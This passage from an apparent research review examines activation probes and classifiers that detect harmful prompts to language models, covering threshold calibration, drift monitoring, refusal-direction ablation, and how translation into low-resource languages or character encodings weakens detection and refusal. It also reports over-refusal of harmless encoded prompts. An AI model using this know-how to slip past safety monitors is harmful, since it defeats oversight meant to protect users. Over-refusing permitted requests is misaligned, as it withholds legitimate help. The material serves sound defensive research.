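A strict threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows how far performance at a strict threshold can diverge from AUROC. Llorente-Saguer used 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts to build two harmfulness directions for each of 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. One direction was a difference of means, and an optimiser adjusted the other to improve how it ranked prompts. He tested both on 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, 250 of which came from XSTest.

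He ran four existing safety classifiers on the same prompts. One was Google's ShieldGemma, which Balani and Panda cite as a warning about AUROC. The last column below shows the recall that each AUROC would imply if harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall implied by equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |
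| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% | 55% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% | 67% |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |

Llorente-Saguer emphasises that recall varied more than ten times as much as AUROC among his own directions. The last column suggests that this is mostly because a small difference in AUROC near the top of its scale implies a large difference in recall. ShieldGemma is the exception, as its recall was 14 points lower than its AUROC would imply, probably because it gave some harmless prompts very high scores. Its recall was lowest when the harmless prompts came only from XSTest, at 14.5% to 30.5% depending on the source of the harmful prompts.

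These percentages are imprecise. With 750 harmless prompts, the seven or eight highest scores determine the 1% threshold. A threshold chosen this way could easily flag from 0.5% to 2% of new harmless prompts from the same sources. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the number Karne used, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The test prompts were also short, plainly worded and in English, so Llama Guard 3's 93% recall here is little evidence of how well it detects harmful prompts with persuasive framing, on which it did badly in Mishra and colleagues' test.

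### A probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on data much less like their training data. The probes used Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This label differs from "harmful". For example, a patient's question about mixing two medicines is high-stakes but harmless, and a request for an insulting limerick may break a content policy even though little is at stake. The study is therefore evidence about how well activation probes generalise, but only indirect evidence about how well they detect harm.

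GPT-4o wrote all the training data. Its first attempts contained telltale words, so the team had it invent situations and then write messages about them in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. They dropped ambiguous examples and those in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. The six test sets covered general chatbot conversations, tool use, medical transcripts, doctor-patient dialogues, mental health and attempts to provoke harmful output. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half the examples in each set were high-stakes. The team didn't train the probe on any of these sets, but they used separate portions of four to choose its design.

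The best probe, which used attention pooling, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe still reacted to single words, flagging a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit but not the same message without "emergency".

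They suggest using the probe as a first stage and a language model as a second. Their system sends the language model the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, where the probe is least certain, rather than all the ones the probe flags. It then averages the two scores. On the test sets, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most uncertain 40% of conversations gave about the same AUROC as using it alone on all of them.

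The median rule suits test sets that are half high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the two classes. In ordinary traffic, nearly all requests are harmless, so the median falls among them. With the bell curves above and one harmful request in 10,000, the tenth of requests closest to the median would include only about 0.1% of the harmful ones. An operator would do better to send the larger model every request that scores above a low threshold. McKenzie and colleagues consider false positive rates of 20% to 40% acceptable for a first stage. In the invented example, a 20% rate gives 98% recall, and the larger model has to process a fifth of the traffic.

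### Choosing the threshold

The builder should not use the test data to set the threshold, and should also avoid the training data, where the two classes are usually too easy to separate. A third group of datasets, from sources unlike the other two, gives a more realistic idea of what will happen in use. If the false positive rate is 1% on the data used to set the threshold and 10% on the test data, the threshold does not transfer.

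The choice of harmless examples matters most, because they alone determine the false positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read model activations, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate when the harmless inputs change. It warns that curated instruction datasets can differ greatly from real chatbot traffic. *CyberCane* (2026) set a phishing detector's threshold for 1% false positives on older legitimate email and applied it to newer email. The actual rate was 1.4% when the older email came from broad mailing-list traffic, but 26.9% when it came from a single academic mailing list.

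A threshold set on only one kind of hard negative can cause many false alarms on other kinds. Mishra and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, matching the model's refusal rate of about 4%. The probe then caught far more harmful prompts than the model refused, but it also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping. The set used to choose a threshold should therefore include ordinary traffic and several kinds of hard negative.

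After fixing the threshold, the builder reports recall and false positives separately for each language, attack style and length range, because an average can hide a failure. For example, David and Fomin found that the instruction to read the message carefully had little effect on Llama's average AUROC. On one dataset, the instruction lowered AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63, but gains on two others offset that loss in the average.

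The false positive limit depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm only triggers a second check, the limit depends mainly on how many second checks the operator can run. The operator can instead assign a penalty to each kind of error and minimise the total penalty, as Kramár and colleagues do for Gemini.

### Resetting it with a few examples

When scores shift, a few labelled examples from the new source may be enough to reset the threshold. Finding the 99th percentile of harmless scores directly takes hundreds of examples at least, because even the highest of 32 harmless scores will fall below about 3% of future ones. If the scores have kept their shape and only moved, however, the builder can estimate the move from their average. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{old}}$ be the mean harmless score where the threshold $t_{\text{old}}$ was set, and $\bar{s}_{\text{new}}$ the mean harmless score on the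 new source:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} + (\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{old}})$$

In the invented case, 32 harmless examples are enough to estimate the new mean to within about 0.35. The true false positive rate would then be between roughly 0.4% and 2.4%, which is crude but far better than 9%. The correction depends on the assumption about shape, however. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores also grew from 1 to 1.5, the false positive rate would be 6% even after the correction.

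*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies the same problem when a developer updates the model but keeps the old probe. It finds that a correction has to account for a change in the spread of the probe's scores as well as a shift in them. It also describes repairs that need no labels. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so an operator can approximate a 1% false positive rate by setting the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of recent requests.

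This shortcut fails when harmful requests are common. Suppose an attack raises their share to 5%, with scores distributed as in the original example. A threshold that always flags the top 1% would rise from 2.33 to about 3.85, and recall would fall from 75% to 20% when the probe is most useful. It is safer to compute the threshold from a period or group of users with little sign of abuse, and to have a person approve large changes.

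Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a related method from Cisco for security classifiers. The method converts each score into the false positive rate that a threshold at that score would give, so a given value keeps its meaning when the classifier changes. For target rates between 0.1% and 10%, the actual rates on held-out data were within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. Berlin assumes that harmless inputs change slowly while attacks change fast. That may be true of one established product, but in *CyberCane*'s results a threshold failed badly when the harmless inputs changed.

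None of these methods improves the ranking. A model update can also damage the ranking, as Llorente-Saguer found when he applied directions built on base models to the chat versions of the same models. In three of four families, AUROC changed by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3, AUROC was 0.922 with the base model's direction and 0.979 with one built on the chat model, while recall at 1% false positives was 17.5% and 75.1%, respectively. He had already reset the threshold for each test, so the only remedy was to build a new direction.

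Retraining can also help when the inputs have changed. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on a few labelled examples from the test sources. As few as 32 examples improved the mean AUROC, and with more, the probes overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language-model monitor. For a builder with new labels, resetting the threshold is the better first step because it takes minutes and cannot make the ranking worse. Retraining can follow if recall is still too low. A successful reset does not prove that the signal is intact. Aziz and colleagues restored many lost refusals in low-resource languages by resetting the threshold, but Balani and Panda object that a weak signal could give the same result.

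### Watching the scores on ordinary traffic

After deployment, the operator can record the median score, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the share of requests flagged each day, without labelling any requests. In the invented example, a million requests a day produce about 10,070 alarms. That number would drop to about 84 if all scores fell by 1.5 and rise to about 92,000 if they rose by 1, so either change would be obvious within a day.

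These figures should be broken down by language, task and length, because the normal level can vary with each. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for hidden triggers planted in a model, tracks a rate that falls when a trigger is present. On clean inputs, the rate averaged 0.83 for school mathematics problems and 0.68 for news summaries. The detector still separated clean from triggered inputs in both tasks, but a threshold chosen for one could be badly wrong for the other. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore look like a fault in the probe or hide a real one.

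For some kinds of input, the operator may have too little data to set a reliable threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies probes on AI agents, recommends that the system not use the alarm for those inputs and rely on other protections, such as limiting what the agent can access and escalating cases.

Watching ordinary traffic will not reveal a jailbreak that lowers only the scores of harmful requests. In the invented example, true alarms would fall from 75 to 20 a day, but total alarms would fall only from about 10,070 to about 10,020, and chance moves the total by about 100 from day to day. Checking a random sample of unflagged requests would not help much, since only about 80 in a million would be harmful. The operator therefore also needs a set of known harmful requests, regularly rewritten in new attack styles, to run through the probe at its current threshold.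 Testing 50 requests per style would be enough to reveal a drop in the detection rate from 75% to 20%, but not a drop to 70%.

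## Testing on new languages

Translating a request changes its language but keeps its meaning, so translation offers the most direct way to compare a probe with a model's refusals. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, running the probe on both versions shows whether its score fell too. Researchers who have tried this disagree about the result. The main question is whether models still represent harm in rare languages but fail to refuse, or represent it less well.

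### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied how refusal carries over from English to other languages. They are a different team from the one that wrote *False Sense of Security*. They built the PolyRefuse dataset by using Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. They gave three open models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the replies back into English and scored them with WildGuard, a moderation model.

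In English, the models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful prompts. The rate stayed below 30% in every other language except Yoruba, where it was 57% for Gemma, 74% for Qwen and 83% for Llama.

The team then extracted a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while the models answered in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language, even Yoruba, where Gemma's rate went from 57% to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Adding the English direction lowered compliance, in Gemma's case to 0% in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. Directions built from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly.

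Translated requests can avoid refusal even if the refusal direction is nearly the same in every language. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together in languages other than English, so that harmful prompts produce a weaker refusal signal. They support this with silhouette scores, which are near 1 when two clusters are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

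The silhouette scores do not explain the results in Yoruba, however. Llama's score was better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet Llama complied with 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen showed the same pattern. Yoruba had the worst separation only on Gemma.

The study also provides more evidence about refusal than about harm. The team built each direction from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, and read the activations after the instruction. They describe their analysis as covering what happens after the model identifies harm. Their claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, which *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) defines as those in which a model reliably refuses harmful prompts. Languages where refusal fails need a separate test.

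### Refusals fall further than the harm score

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of it, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The low-resource group contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

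| Refused, harmful / harmless | 10 high-resource | 7 medium-resource | 6 low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% / 1.1% | 78.9% / 1.7% | 43.9% / 9.8% |

Aziz and colleagues call the failure selective because the models still refused fairly few harmless prompts (9.8%). But that rate is about nine times as high as in high-resource languages, so the models got worse both at refusing harmful prompts and at answering harmless ones. In some cases, their refusals hardly depended on whether the prompt was harmful. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful and 5.4% of harmless prompts in Amharic, and 43.5% of harmful and 39.8% of harmless prompts in Yoruba.

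To see whether the harm score failed too, the team built a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined. They read it at the middle layer where ablating it reduced refusals most. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance in all of them, including those where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

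Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the model still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but many harmful prompts no longer score high enough to trigger a refusal. However, if only the harmful prompts' scores fell, resetting the threshold would not fully fix the problem.

The team next added the direction to Qwen's activations in increasing amounts. Refusals of harmful prompts rose in all three groups, but peaked at a larger amount in low-resource languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar recovery in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba using only English activations, although the method failed where the refusal rate before steering was very low or very high.

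These experiments show that the direction can still cause refusals in rare languages, but not that the model had recognised the harm, because adding a direction like this also makes models refuse harmless requests.

### Turning the harm score into refusals

Aziz and colleagues then tested whether the harm score was good enough to decide when to refuse. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and described each prompt by its coordinates in the ten-dimensional space these directions span. A logistic classifier used those ten numbers to label prompts as harmful or harmless. They added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to the classifier's training data and reset its threshold.

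They call the result a few-shot latent gate. The gate adds the harmfulness direction when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, to push the model towards refusing, and ablates the direction when the label is harmless. They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts, in percentage points.

Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, the gate raised selectivity from 34.0 to 54.5. It increased refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless prompts from 9.9% to 12.7%. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached selectivities of 33.6 and 6.8 with the same examples. CAST therefore gave no improvement on average, and AdaSteer lowered selectivity by making the models refuse 52.8% of harmless prompts.

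Llama's selectivity depended on examples in the target languages. It fell from 26.6 to 19.0 when the team used only data from high-resource languages, and rose to 41.5 when they added 64 examples in each target language.

The gate's classifier also makes it possible to compare detection directly with refusal. All figures in the table are shares of the harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages.

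| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before steering | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 84.5% | 90.6% | 67.9% |
| Flagged, but not refused even after steering | 25.3% | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| Missed by the classifier and not refused | 12.0% | 8.6% | 25.9% |

The classifier flagged at least 56% of the harmful prompts without the unmodified Qwen refusing them, even assuming that it also flagged every prompt Qwen refused. The same calculation gives at least 20% for Gemma and 35% for Llama. These gaps between detection and refusal are large, but their significance depends on how many harmless prompts the classifier also flags. Its F1 score in low-resource languages, averaged over calibration sets of 0 to 64 examples per class, was 0.90 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama. Flagging every prompt in this test set would give an F1 score of 0.70, so Llama's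 classifier was barely useful on average.

Some harmful prompts were still not refused after steering, which is a different problem that no threshold can fix. On Qwen, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, and the gate added the direction for all of them, but 52.1% of all the harmful Amharic prompts were flagged and still not refused. On Gemma, by contrast, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had missed.

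Some of these unrefused prompts may not have received harmful help. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals, so a reply in broken Amharic could count as a non-refusal without giving any help.

The judge also mislabelled some replies. In the audit of 600 replies, it labelled 32 answers as refusals and missed 13 real refusals, so it counted 146 refusals where people counted 127. The refusal rates in low-resource languages are therefore probably somewhat too high. The team did not audit replies in other languages, where judges sometimes disagreed widely. For example, Llama refused 50.5% of harmful prompts in Korean according to GPT-4o-mini and 95.6% according to PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation model. The evidence that refusal rates fall in low-resource languages is stronger. A third judge, Qwen3Guard, covered four of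 the six languages, and its average harmful refusal rates in those four were within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini's on all three models.

### The objection from hard negatives

Balani and Panda argue that this high AUROC depends on easy negatives. Since PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are everyday Alpaca instructions, a probe could separate them from the harmful ones by topic or wording. Even a weak signal of harm could then explain the refusals the gate recovered.

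Balani and Panda trained linear probes on English prompts and tested them on nine other languages, using Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. The easy test paired AdvBench with Alpaca, and the hard test used XSTest. They translated all the prompts with NLLB, an open translation model. For each test, they used the layer that worked best in English. The table shows the AUROC for English and six of the nine other languages.

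| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On easy negatives, the probes worked almost perfectly in nearly every language. On hard negatives, they still worked well in high- and medium-resource languages but much less well in the three low-resource ones. For Qwen in Amharic, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than guessing.

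Bad translation could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely the characters matched the originals, from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but the AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality, as measured this way, does not explain why the drops differ.

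They also tested tokenization as a possible cause of the loss in AUROC. Tokenizers split words from rare languages into more pieces, which may spread the meaning over more tokens and weaken the signal at the last token. Qwen used 8.19 tokens per English word in Telugu and 1.07 in Mandarin. But Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

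On Qwen, the correlation between a language's resource group and its drop in AUROC was 0.70 after controlling for translation quality. After also controlling for tokenization, it fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of scarce training data from the effect of splitting words into many pieces.

### What the hard negatives measured

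Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest* and then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe contrasts, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Balani and Panda mistakenly describe these contrasts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. They labelled the contrasts as harmful when they trained their probes, so the mistake does not affect their results.

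Translation is a more serious problem, because many of XSTest's safe prompts depend on English double meanings, such as "execute a plan" or "kill time". A translator may choose a word that can only mean putting someone to death, which turns a harmless prompt into a harmful or meaningless one. That word may become "execute" again when translated back into English, so the similarity scores cannot rule out this kind of error. A native speaker would have to check the prompts.

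Balani and Panda also trained each probe on all 450 English prompts and then tested it on translations of those same prompts. Each Qwen activation has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe has more than enough parameters to fit every training prompt individually. If a French prompt produces nearly the same activation as its English original, the probe will score it correctly even if it has learned nothing general about harm. Part of the drop in Amharic could then occur only because the activations for Amharic translations are further from those of the originals. The English score may also be too high, since cross-validation could have put the two prompts of an XSTest pair in different folds. Aziz and colleagues kept their training and test prompts separate.

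Another possible explanation would favour Aziz and colleagues. Balani and Panda formatted each prompt with an empty assistant turn and read its last token, which was probably part of the chat template. On hard negatives, they read layer 23 of Qwen's 28 layers. Zhao and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both found that late layers at the last template token mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A probe there might fail in Amharic simply because Qwen rarely refuses harmful requests in that language. Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, so this explanation cannot be tested with their data.

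The two tests also differed in their harmful prompts, their training data and the layer they used, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. Both models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may reduce their performance more in rare languages than in common ones.

None of this resolves the basic objection. Tests with matched pairs have exposed the same weakness in English, and Aziz and colleagues never tested their direction or gate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

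### Harm phrased in local terms

Prompts translated from English carry over assumptions about what is harmful and how people ask for it. Aziz and colleagues went further and tested their gate on IndoSafety, a collection that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It covers local risks such as religious tensions, regional separatism and supernatural claims.

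The unmodified models refused 6.0% to 16.2% of these harmful prompts, and the gate raised this to between 60.4% and 88.7%. Its classifier missed about 5% of the prompts overall and 2.4% to 3.3% of the 1,316 about regional sensitivities. On this evidence, local subjects were no harder to detect than others. But the harmless prompts again came from PolyRefuse, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising sensitive topics. In a further test of the classifiers, most of the errors were on prompts about private data, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. These prompts use less openly alarming words.

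In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared translated and locally phrased versions of the same requests. They used Google Translate to translate harmful prompts from the Do-Not-Answer collection into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each one as people in their community would phrase it.

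For each language, the team took the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on safe ones at layer 16. With $r_{\text{en}}$ for this difference in English and $r_{\ell}$ for the same difference in language $\ell$, they computed how much of the English signal remained:

$$R_\ell = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that harmful and safe prompts in the new language are as far apart along the English direction as English ones are. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average. For translated prompts, the value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27.3%. Local phrasing changed the values by at most about 3 percentage points.

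This conflicts with the results of Aziz and colleagues. Both teams tested Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Oppong and colleagues found a negative value in three of the four combinations of language and model, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored clearly higher than harmless ones in all four.

The choice of safe prompts may explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their safe Twi text from a parallel English-Twi collection and the rest from two other instruction datasets. In each language, the harmful and safe prompts therefore also differ in which dataset they came from, which could hide a harm signal the languages share. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same safe prompts in every language. So did Wang and colleagues, who found the directions were roughly parallel. The studies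 also used different harmful prompts and mostly different layers.

The evidence that local phrasing made little difference is also weak. The directions for translated and local prompts were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, but the team subtracted the same average for safe prompts from both, which makes them more alike. Some rewrites also changed very little. In one Swahili request about a fake bank account, the only change was from "bandia" to "feki", which both mean "fake". A stronger test would use idioms, slang or coded terms that have no direct English equivalent.

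To measure refusal, Oppong and colleagues computed the probability that a model would produce one of a list of stock refusal phrases. This probability averaged 1.05% for translated prompts and 1.15% for local ones. These figures are not refusal rates, since a model may decline in other words. Some prompts, such as one asking the chatbot to prescribe antidepressants, also don't call for a flat refusal.

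The replies suggest a third explanation for the missing refusals, which is that the model did not understand the request. Qwen answered one Twi prompt in French and guessed that it was written in Wolof. When asked in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral appeared to agree. Oppong and colleagues present this reply as a case where the model clearly understood the request and failed to refuse it, but the note accompanying the reply says the model's understanding was limited.

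### An experiment that would decide

Aziz and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, a direction learned from common languages still separates openly harmful requests from translated everyday instructions in rare languages. The models therefore keep some information that correlates with harm there. But this does not support the stronger claim in the paper's title that low-resource failures are "not representation failures", because the scores weaken and nobody has shown that they can distinguish harm from sensitive topics in these languages. Balani and Panda's results do not prove that the harm representation has degraded either, because a probe trained on English could also fail if the model represents harm along a different direction in another language.

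The gap between what a probe flags and what Qwen refuses may vary by language. Suppose that Balani and Panda's hard AUROCs for Qwen are right, and that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. In Swahili, a probe with an AUROC of 0.786 would flag about 41% of harmful prompts at Qwen's harmless refusal rate of 9.0%, whereas Qwen refused 22.9%. The same calculation for Amharic, with an AUROC of 0.561, gives about 8%, compared with the 4.4% that Qwen refused. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different prompts, but they allow for a real gap in Swahili and almost none in Amharic.

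Balani and Panda propose adding the English direction to the activations to see whether the separation returns. This shifts every linear probe score equally at the layer where the vector is added, so it cannot restore the separation there. Any improvement would have to come from its effect on later layers.

A quicker test is to run the gate on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, in the same six languages. If the refusal rate on these requests stays near 13%, the harm score can be used to separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If the model starts refusing most of them, the gate has mainly been responding to topic or wording.

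A full experiment would need native speakers to write matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests directly in languages such as Swahili, Amharic and Hindi, with separate pairs for training and testing. The builder would train one probe on English pairs and another on pairs in the target language, and read both at the last instruction token to limit the influence of expected refusal. A word-count classifier would test whether wording alone predicts the labels. Native speakers would sort the replies into refusals, harmful help and nonsense. The model would also translate each request into English to check whether it understood the request. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result in a language where the model gives harmful help or nonsense when it should refuse.

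| Result on new pairs | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The English probe separates the pairs | The model represents the harm much as it does in English but does not act on it, as Aziz and colleagues argue |
| Only the target-language probe separates them | The model represents the harm along a different direction |
| Neither probe separates them, but the model translates the requests correctly | The model understands the text, but its harm signal is too weak for a linear probe, as Balani and Panda argue |
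| Neither probe separates them, and the translations are wrong | The model does not understand the language well enough to judge harm |

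## Testing on encoded and misspelled text

Training data usually includes at least a little text in a rare language, but a model may be unable to decode a request in a cipher. An encoding changes the characters of a text by a fixed rule, such as swapping letters, replacing them with numbers or using look-alike characters from another alphabet. A probe uses only the model's activations, so it can detect harm in encoded text only if the model has decoded the text. Otherwise, the activations contain no harm to detect, and a low score isn't a failure of the probe. The model also couldn't give useful help with such a request.

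### Checking that the model can read the text

The simplest way to check whether a model can read encoded prompts is to ask it to restate each one in plain words. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* did this with four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. All four models could restate most prompts written with look-alike characters. With bold-style characters, three models restated every prompt, but Mistral-7B restated none. Mistral also refused every prompt in that encoding, harmful or harmless, so its perfect refusal rate on the harmful ones is evidence only that it could not read them.

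The decoding check has to cover both harmful and harmless prompts, because if a model decodes harmful prompts more often, a difference in refusals may only reflect the difference in decoding. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding, the two decoding rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. The scoring rule also has to allow small deviations, since an early rule that required an exact match wrongly marked 328 nearly perfect restatements as failures.

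A model may pass this check even if the prompt's meaning is not available in the activations that a probe on the request reads. When restating a prompt, the model can decode it piece by piece, using the words it has already written, but the probe reads activations from before the model has written anything.

### Harmless prompts in the same encoding

Most evaluations of encoded attacks send only harmful requests and report how many the model refuses. A high refusal rate could mean that the model recognised the harm, or that it refuses anything in that format. Harmless prompts in the same encoding distinguish these explanations. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reviewed eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that reported how often harmless prompts were wrongly flagged after the same transformation. (Wei and colleagues had included a harmless control in 2023,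 but it was a single prompt.)

Encoded attacks usually come inside a template with instructions that identify the encoding and tell the model to work with it, so the researchers also put unencoded prompts inside that template. The table shows their results for look-alike characters.

| Refused, harmful / harmless | Plain text | Plain text in the template | Encoded text in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
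| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

On encoded text, Llama refused 98% of harmful prompts and 99% of harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a prompt was harmful. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would rank it as the safest of the four models. Qwen refused the smallest share of harmful prompts but was the best at telling the two kinds apart.

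The middle column shows that the template alone can cause refusals. Llama refused 83% of harmless prompts when the template surrounded ordinary readable text. The template hardly affected Qwen, whose extra refusals came from the changed characters. Someone who compared only plain and encoded prompts would attribute both models' extra refusals to the encoding.

Measuring refusals only on harmful prompts can also hide an improvement. Tülu's developers released checkpoints from three successive stages of its training. The first checkpoint refused 99% of encoded harmful prompts and the last refused 94%, which looks like no change or a slight loss of safety. But refusals of encoded harmless prompts fell from 79% to 48%, so the difference between the two rates, which Aziz and colleagues call selectivity, rose from 20 to 46 points.

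In these figures, the judge counted replies as refusals even when they merely repeated the encoded text or were irrelevant. Two other language models relabelled a sample of 200 replies and classed about half to two thirds of the judged refusals as repetition or irrelevance. The researchers dropped encodings where removing repeated text changed selectivity too much, and look-alike characters passed that test on all four models. The loss of selectivity is therefore fairly well supported, but many of the replies counted as refusals were not decisions to decline.

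### A probe result that the researchers withdrew

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also tested whether the models still represented harm when their refusals no longer tracked it. The researchers built a harm direction from activations on the plain prompts and used it, without refitting, to score the encoded ones. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on all four models. They later withdrew their interpretation of this result as strong evidence of a detection-refusal gap.

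The test had the same weakness as Balani and Panda's test on translated prompts, because it encoded the same prompts that were used to fit the direction. The probe could therefore score well by matching each encoded prompt to its plain version. On prompts left out of the fit, AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811.

The study's other controls could not detect this error. The researchers used them on a separate probe, meant to show whether a model had represented the content of an encoded prompt. The first was a permutation test, which compares the probe's score with its scores after the labels are shuffled. The probe passed on 14 of 15 encodings. A permutation test shows that a result is unlikely to be luck, but not what the probe is using. In this collection, harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654.

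Next, they ran the probe on encodings that the models demonstrably could not decode. Any signal there must come from something other than the text's meaning, so for an encoding to pass, they required the probe's score on it to exceed the average score on the undecodable encodings by two standard deviations. Only two encodings passed this stricter test.

However, a floor set this way doesn't show whether test prompts were also used in training. When a model can't decode a text, its activation doesn't resemble the one for the plain version, so training on the plain version helps the probe very little. It helps a lot only when the model reads the encoding well, so repeated prompts inflate the scores that the floor is supposed to check while the floor stays low. The only solution is to hold out prompts, keeping each one in the same split as all its encoded, translated or reworded versions.

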